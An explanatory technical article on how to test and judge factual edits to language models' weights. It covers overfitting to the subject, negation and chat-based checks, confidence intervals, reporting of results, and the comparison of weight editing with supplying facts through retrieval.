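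The PN scores on CounterFact, ZsRE and MQuAKE are mostly in the same range as the two Llama figures. The models and questions differ, so the exact differences between the scores are not meaningful, but a PN score of 70 per cent is not enough to show that an edit is faulty.

Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Their experiments suggest that this happens because a model handles negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting another of the same kind, and the suppression can be too weak for a strongly supported answer. Editing methods make the target very probable, so an edit could fail this test even if it had changed the fact properly.

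A right-or-wrong score also misses much of the effect of the word "not". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six unedited models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer was more probable in only 45 to 58 per cent of cases, no better than guessing. But in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, adding the negation raised the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. The models had responded to "not", but attention in their later layers then favoured the familiar association. When the researchers blocked that attention in Llama-3.1, accuracy rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. They traced these shortcuts to the models' original training, so a shortcut found after an edit may predate it.

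The better measure is therefore how far the negation moves the balance between two answers:

shift = log [P(target | "is") / P(other | "is")] − log [P(target | "is not") / P(other | "is not")]

For an edited fact, the old answer can serve as the other answer. The tester computes the same shift for facts the unedited model knows, with the known answer in place of the target. If the shift is clear for known facts but slight for edited ones, the edit has probably tied the target to the subject's name.

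In the NP tests, the edit inserts the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, which is true and consistent with the model's original answer, "French". Yet on CounterFact, models edited this way with MEMIT still gave the target, here "English", 81.5 per cent of the time. The method's design explains this. The word "not" comes after the name, so it can't affect the key, and the search looks for a value that makes "English" likely after "is not". Because models treat the two prompts so similarly, the same value also makes "English" likely after "is". This is a good reason not to use these methods for negated facts. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary edit ignores the relation, because "is" and "is not" differ much less than "mother tongue" and "profession" do.

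A low PN score isn't always a good sign either. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes LAMA-Neg, an older set of negated facts on which any answer but the original counts as correct, so a broken model that repeats one syllable passes. Yoon and colleagues avoid this by also checking that the new answer has the right type, for example another city. Without that check, it is unclear how much of the low PN score on WikiCounterfact came from models that understood the negation.

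Of the three controls, asking about another relation of the same subject gives the clearest evidence. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B overfits on only 2.18 per cent of these questions, compared with 72.93 per cent after MEMIT edits, so the editing must cause nearly all of the overfitting.

### The same edits in chat

Ye and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict their overfitting rates. They gave edited models EVOKE's multi-hop questions as ordinary chat messages, with no added instructions, and let them reply freely. The judge scored how well each reply used the new fact, and the average was converted to a scale of 100. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 after ROME edits, up from 6.4 before them. The replies read naturally, with a fluency score of 90.2.

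The model usually either used the edit properly or didn't use it at all, which the average score doesn't show. The judge gave 56.7 per cent of replies the top score and 24.2 per cent a zero. A zero means the reply used the old fact, rejected the new one or was empty.

One MEMIT edit changed the location of Wanne-Eickel Central Station in Qwen from Germany to Switzerland. When asked for the official languages of the station's country, Qwen placed the station in Switzerland and listed German, French, Italian and Romansh.

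On the EVOKE completions, the ROME edits to the same model overfitted to the subject 67.25 per cent of the time. Both results can hold because a multi-hop question begins with the edited relation. To name the languages, the model first has to say which country the station is in, and the target is the right answer to that step. A model that wrote "Switzerland" at every mention of the station would also get this step right. The next step relies on facts about Switzerland, which the edit did not change. In chat, the model can write the target and then continue to the final answer. In a completion test, the prompt ends where the final answer should begin, so the target competes directly with that answer. Ye and colleagues found that 81.3 per cent of the edited model's correct chat replies worked through the steps in order, compared with 75 per cent of the unedited model's.

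The chat result is good evidence that a model can reason with an edited fact, but it doesn't count against the reflex, because the chat test included no questions about other relations of the subject. Qwen might answer a question about the station's age with a year, as it should, or with "Switzerland". A model trained to hold conversations may well be less likely to answer wrongly with a country, but that would need to be tested.

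One of the published replies suggests that edits do affect other facts in chat, though not as a reflex. The edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play by Federico García Lorca, to Tamil. When asked where that language is official, Qwen correctly named places in India and also Sri Lanka, but it wrongly described the work as a Tamil epic poem. The judge's rubric focuses on the use of the new fact, and a reply with a mild extra error can still get four points out of five, so this kind of damage hardly lowers the score.

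Success in chat also depends on the method and the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROME scored 55.0, fine-tuning 17.8 and MEND 9.6. MEMIT scored 47.4 on the weakest of the four models and 60.8 on the strongest, which fits Ye and colleagues' view that better reasoning lets a model do more with an edit. However, four models from three families are limited evidence for a trend.

### Completions or chat replies?

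The control questions should test the model in the way people will use it. For a chat assistant, that means asking for full replies in its normal chat format. A completion test can still give an early warning, because it can detect a rise in the target's probability before the target appears in any reply. But chat replies may still be correct after a poor completion result, and the model may still get other facts about the subject wrong after a good multi-hop score in chat.

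For each edit that passes the edited wording and its paraphrases, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Ask about several other relations of the subject, and compare the answers with those saved before the edit.
2. Include at least one question whose answer is of the same type as the target. For Grete Stern, "Who taught her photography?" is a harder test than "What was her profession?", because "Horacio Coppola" is a possible answer to it.
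3. Leave out relations that the edit ought to change. If a station moves to Switzerland, its official language should change too, but its opening date should not.
4. Add negated and true-or-false questions, and ask the same kinds of question about facts that the unedited model knows.
5. In chat, add questions that need the new fact as a first step, and record the intermediate answer separately from the final one.

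The tester should read the whole reply, not only look for the target. In an example from *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single edit made a model answer that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. The edit scored perfectly on success and locality, but it also changed the model's answer about Thompson's teammate Steph Curry. Before the edit, the answer was that Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, the reply credited him with a championship at the Toronto Raptors.

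## Turning the labels into a verdict

Each edit now has a label for the edited wording, one for each paraphrase and one for each control question. Someone then has to decide which edits to keep. The same labels can make a batch of edits look like a success or a failure, depending on how the tester combines them.

### Three scores from the same answers

Suppose a team makes 200 corrections to one model and tests each with the edited wording and five paraphrases. All figures in this example are invented.

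| Answer to the edited wording | Edits | Results on the five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | 96 hold on all five, 39 on some, 15 on none |
| Partial | 22 | – |
| Wrong | 28 | – |

The team could report any of three success rates:

- **81.6 per cent by match ratio**, the share of target tokens in the right place. If partial answers average 0.6 and wrong ones score zero, this is (150 + 22 × 0.6) / 200.
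- **75 per cent by correct answers**, which is 150 / 200.
- **48 per cent by success on every wording**, which is 96 / 200.

All three figures are calculated correctly. The first measures how much of the target text the model reproduces, which is of little use to anyone asking a question. The second is the success rate for people who use the same wording as the edit. The third counts the edits that worked with every wording the team tried, so it is the best guide to how many need no further work.

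### What the confidence interval covers

A different 200 facts would have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval estimates how much the result could vary for this reason. For k successes in n edits, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 96 successes in 200 edits, this gives a 95 per cent interval of about 41 to 55 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that if the team repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true success rate. People often misread this as a 95 per cent chance that the true rate lies in this particular interval.

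A "true rate" must also refer to a population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set. Here, that set would be all the facts the team might edit in the same way. If the 200 facts all concern famous people, the interval doesn't apply to edits about obscure ones. It also doesn't account for a judge's mistakes, an unlucky choice of paraphrases or the effect of making 2,000 edits instead of 200. Edits in the same model can interfere with each other, so their results aren't fully independent and the interval may be too narrow.

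The calculation should use the edit as its unit rather the prompt. The team has 1,000 answers to paraphrases, but the five answers about each fact tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them all as independent would make the score look far more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Counting an edit as a success only if it works on every wording avoids the problem, because each edit then contributes one result.

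Miller recommends a simpler interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives almost the same result here. Bowyer and colleagues object to it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, mainly because it is too narrow. It fails most clearly when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If 20 out of 20 edits succeed, the simple interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent, as though the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent. The choice of interval therefore matters most for small groups within a larger test, such as the 20 edits that concern medicines.

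### What to report

A minimum report for the invented batch could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Edited wording | 150 correct, 22 partial, 28 wrong |
| Success on every wording | 96 of 200 (95% interval 41–55%) |
| Loss rate, any of five paraphrases | 54 of 150 (36%), against 20% for known facts that nobody edited |
| Wrong answers | 17 old answers, 7 other answers, 1 refusal, 3 nonsense |
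| Control questions | 12 of the 96 edits put the target into an answer about another relation |
| Locality | 184 of 200 unrelated answers unchanged |
| Test settings | Model, editing method and its settings, number of edits in the same copy, prompt format, decoding and stopping rule, judge and its agreement with people on each label, source of the paraphrases |

Counts are more useful than percentages because readers can calculate other scores from them. For instance, the 20 per cent baseline shows that ordinary sensitivity to wording accounts for part of the 36 per cent loss rate. If the two causes are independent, the loss rate due to the edits alone is (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 20 per cent.

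The team should also publish how many paraphrases each edit passed. Without those counts, average success on the paraphrases of the 150 working edits could be anywhere from 69 per cent (if each of the 39 mixed cases passed one paraphrase) to 85 per cent (if each passed four).

Some recent work already reports several of these items. *CrispEdit* (2026), which presents a weight-editing method, tests 3,000 edits with free generation and a judge. It prompts the model with and without a question-and-answer context, and measures general ability on five other benchmarks.

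### How much failure is acceptable

No single pass mark suits every use, because the harm from each kind of failure varies.

In a trivia game, an old answer or half a name does a player very little harm, and the 39 edits that work for only some wordings are still an improvement. Damage to unrelated answers matters more. In the invented batch, 8 per cent of them changed. If the game covers 10,000 other facts, about 800 answers would change, while the edits would correct at most 150. Some of the changes may be harmless or even improvements, but the team would need to check them before releasing the model.

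When the question asks for a person's name, the same answer can be correct for one use and partial for another. "Coppola" is enough in a conversation about Grete Stern's husband, but an archive's catalogue entry needs "Horacio Coppola". "Horacio Weber" is worse for the archive than a refusal, because it looks complete and gives the cataloguer no reason to check it. Loss under paraphrase may not matter for the archive. If its software always sends the question in the edited wording, success on that wording is the score to use.

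For a drug dose, partial answers can be the most dangerous kind. Suppose the target is "7.5 mg once a week" and the model omits "once a week". A patient who takes that dose every day gets seven times the intended amount, though the answer would still have a fairly high match ratio. A nonsensical answer would be safer because the patient would notice it. Patients also phrase their questions in many ways, so the edit has to work for all of those phrasings.

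Even a perfect result on a small test is weak evidence that an edit meets a 99 per cent standard. The lower end of the Wilson interval reaches 99 per cent only after about 380 successes without a failure. For doses, it is better to put the current dosing instructions in the prompt and show them to the reader than to rely on the model's memory.

### Supplying the fact in the prompt

Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), the baseline from He and colleagues, handles a question in three steps:

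1. A search model called Contriever converts the question and the stored sentences into vectors and finds the sentences closest to the question.
2. The language model picks the sentence that best fits the question, or replies that none is relevant.
3. The model answers with the chosen sentence in its prompt, or from memory if it chose none.

On ZsRE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCR scored 84.40 per cent on reliability and 75.56 per cent on generalization, both well above AlphaEdit's scores. The gap was much wider on portability, where SCR scored 46.41 per cent and AlphaEdit 8.56 per cent.

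SCR can fail too. In a follow-up study, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) report that SCR's reliability fell from 97.0 per cent with ten stored facts to 84.8 per cent with 1,000. With 1,000 facts, it scored 76 per cent when the search returned one sentence and 91 per cent when it returned five. Many of its failures must therefore come from the search missing the right sentence rather than the model failing to use it.

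SCR also changes answers to unrelated questions. In an exact-match test after sequential editing, it left only 46 per cent of them unchanged, probably because it often added a fact to a question that didn't need one. AlphaEdit left 1.3 per cent unchanged. SCR's changes may have been mostly harmless, since its accuracy on unrelated ZsRE questions was no lower than the unedited model's.

Standard tests can hide this fault. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) took 1,689 questions from three test sets and tried every action that a system with stored edits could take on each one. Ignoring the stored facts was never the only action that gave the right answer, because every question was about an edited fact. A system that always applied the nearest stored fact would lose no marks on such a test, but in use it would give wrong answers to people asking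 about something else. Testers who choose this remedy need to add questions that no stored fact applies to.

### The case for editing the weights

A weight edit needs no search when a question arrives and takes up no space in the prompt. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit and then 0.83 seconds per question. SCR needed no editing time but took 1.75 seconds per question with 1,000 stored facts. At those speeds, the time AlphaEdit saves on questions would make up for the time spent on 1,000 edits after about 15,000 questions, which a busy service could receive in a day.

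Weight edits are also the only option for someone who publishes a model for others to run and can't control their prompts. But the edits work only in that model. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that each new generation of models needs the edits again, so the team should keep a written record of the facts even if it edits the weights.

Whether weight edits can match retrieval on accuracy depends heavily on the test. On CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B, Singh reports 99.7 per cent for ROME on the edited wording and 94.9 per cent on neighbouring facts, compared with 79.8 and 41.2 per cent for retrieval. These figures use the EasyEdit toolkit's built-in scoring, which can overstate accuracy. WISE scored 100 per cent on GPT-J by that measure, but only 66.67 per cent in a smaller test of the text the model generated.

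On RippleEdits, where Singh scored generated text throughout, the order reversed. With Qwen, retrieval scored 43.8 per cent and ROME scored 14.5, slightly below the unedited model. ROME improved answers about the consequences of an edit but damaged other facts about the same subject. Accuracy on those facts fell from 37.2 to 10.7 per cent, even though each ROME edit was made to a fresh copy of the model.

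The strongest 2026 evidence against plain retrieval comes from a method that improves on it. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, present CoT2Edit, which trains a model once to reason from facts in its prompt. The model first learns from about 2,000 worked examples, and reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers in the right format. After that, each new fact only has to go into a searchable store. These are the results for Llama3-8B on ZsRE, in per cent:

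| Method | Edited wording | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 88.78 | 79.35 | 30.70 |
| CoT2Edit without the training | 59.32 | 54.17 | 100 |
| CoT2Edit | 93.17 | 92.14 | 73.13 |

Without the training, retrieval does far worse than AlphaEdit, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the paraphrase score here only measures whether the target is more probable than the old answer, and the untrained version uses the single closest fact instead of choosing among several, as SCR does. Still, the result suggests that retrieval doesn't automatically work well. CoT2Edit does change the weights, but to teach the model a skill rather than the facts themselves, so its success supports putting facts in the prompt of a model trained to use them. The training also lowers locality from 100 to 73.13 per cent.

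Combining weight edits with retrieval seems to add little over retrieval alone. After 1,000 edits, Ren and colleagues added SCR's retrieval to the AlphaEdit model, which raised its reliability from 74.0 to 85.3 per cent. SCR alone scored 84.8 and did much better on portability (46.3 versus 29.5 per cent). With MEMIT, the combination scored zero after 500 edits, because the model could no longer write and so couldn't use a fact in its prompt.

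Editing may also make a model worse at judging which retrieved document to believe, a skill that retrieval depends on. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), a model with 1,000 edits was substantially worse at this, although it answered multiple-choice questions as well as before.

Ren and colleagues think weight edits may still work under carefully limited conditions. The most promising case would be a few stable facts that people ask about often.

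### From the labels to a decision

Each pattern in the invented batch leads to a different next step:

| Edits | Pattern | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Partial answer to the edited wording | Check the target and the scoring |
| 28 | Wrong answer to the edited wording | Repeat the edit alone |
| 54 | Correct, but lost on at least one paraphrase | Add paraphrases to the edit |
| 12 | Correct on every wording, but fails a control question | Undo the edit |
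| 84 | Passes every test | Keep, then retest |

Checking comes first because it takes little effort and can change the other counts. Some of the 22 partial answers may be acceptable short forms, and some targets may be out of date or misspelled. If nearly every answer in a batch is the old one, the team should also confirm that it tested the edited model. Singh found that one EasyEdit setting restores the original weights as soon as the edit finishes, so any later answers come from the unedited model.

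Repeating a failed edit in a fresh copy of the model helps show whether the edit itself is bad or the original copy had too many edits. Ren and colleagues tested ROME on two groups of facts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Single edits succeeded 83 and 78 per cent of the time, but after 50 edits in the same copy the rates were 6 and 0 per cent. If the edit works alone, the team should make fewer edits per copy or change the method. If it fails again, the team should put the fact in the prompt.

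The 54 edits lost under paraphrase need to be redone with several wordings of each fact, then tested with wordings that weren't used in the edit. If an edit still fails, the fact can go in the prompt too.

How easily the team can undo an edit depends on where it is stored. If it is in added memory, deleting its entry is enough. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) shows this on a few ZsRE questions, where deleting one edit's key restored the original answer and left the other edits working. The safest way to undo an edit to the model's weights is to restore a saved copy of the original model and reapply only the edits worth keeping.

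Removing edits without a saved copy is much less dependable. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) tried to reverse 1,000 edits by filtering the changed weights, and had more success with smaller models. In one example, an edit had changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer for the official language of the Timurid Empire from "Persian" to "Portuguese". After the reversal, the model answered "English". *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) proposes a method for the harder task of reversing chosen edits while keeping the rest.

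For a trivia game, the team could keep the 84 edits that passed every test, provided that the damage to other answers is small. For drug doses, it should move the whole batch into the prompt. The team can't assume that the 84 edits will go on working, because reapplying them without the other 116 changes how they interfere with each other, and some will have passed by luck. An edit with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each paraphrase has a 59 per cent chance of passing all five. Even if it does, it has a 41 per cent chance of failing at least one of five new paraphrases.
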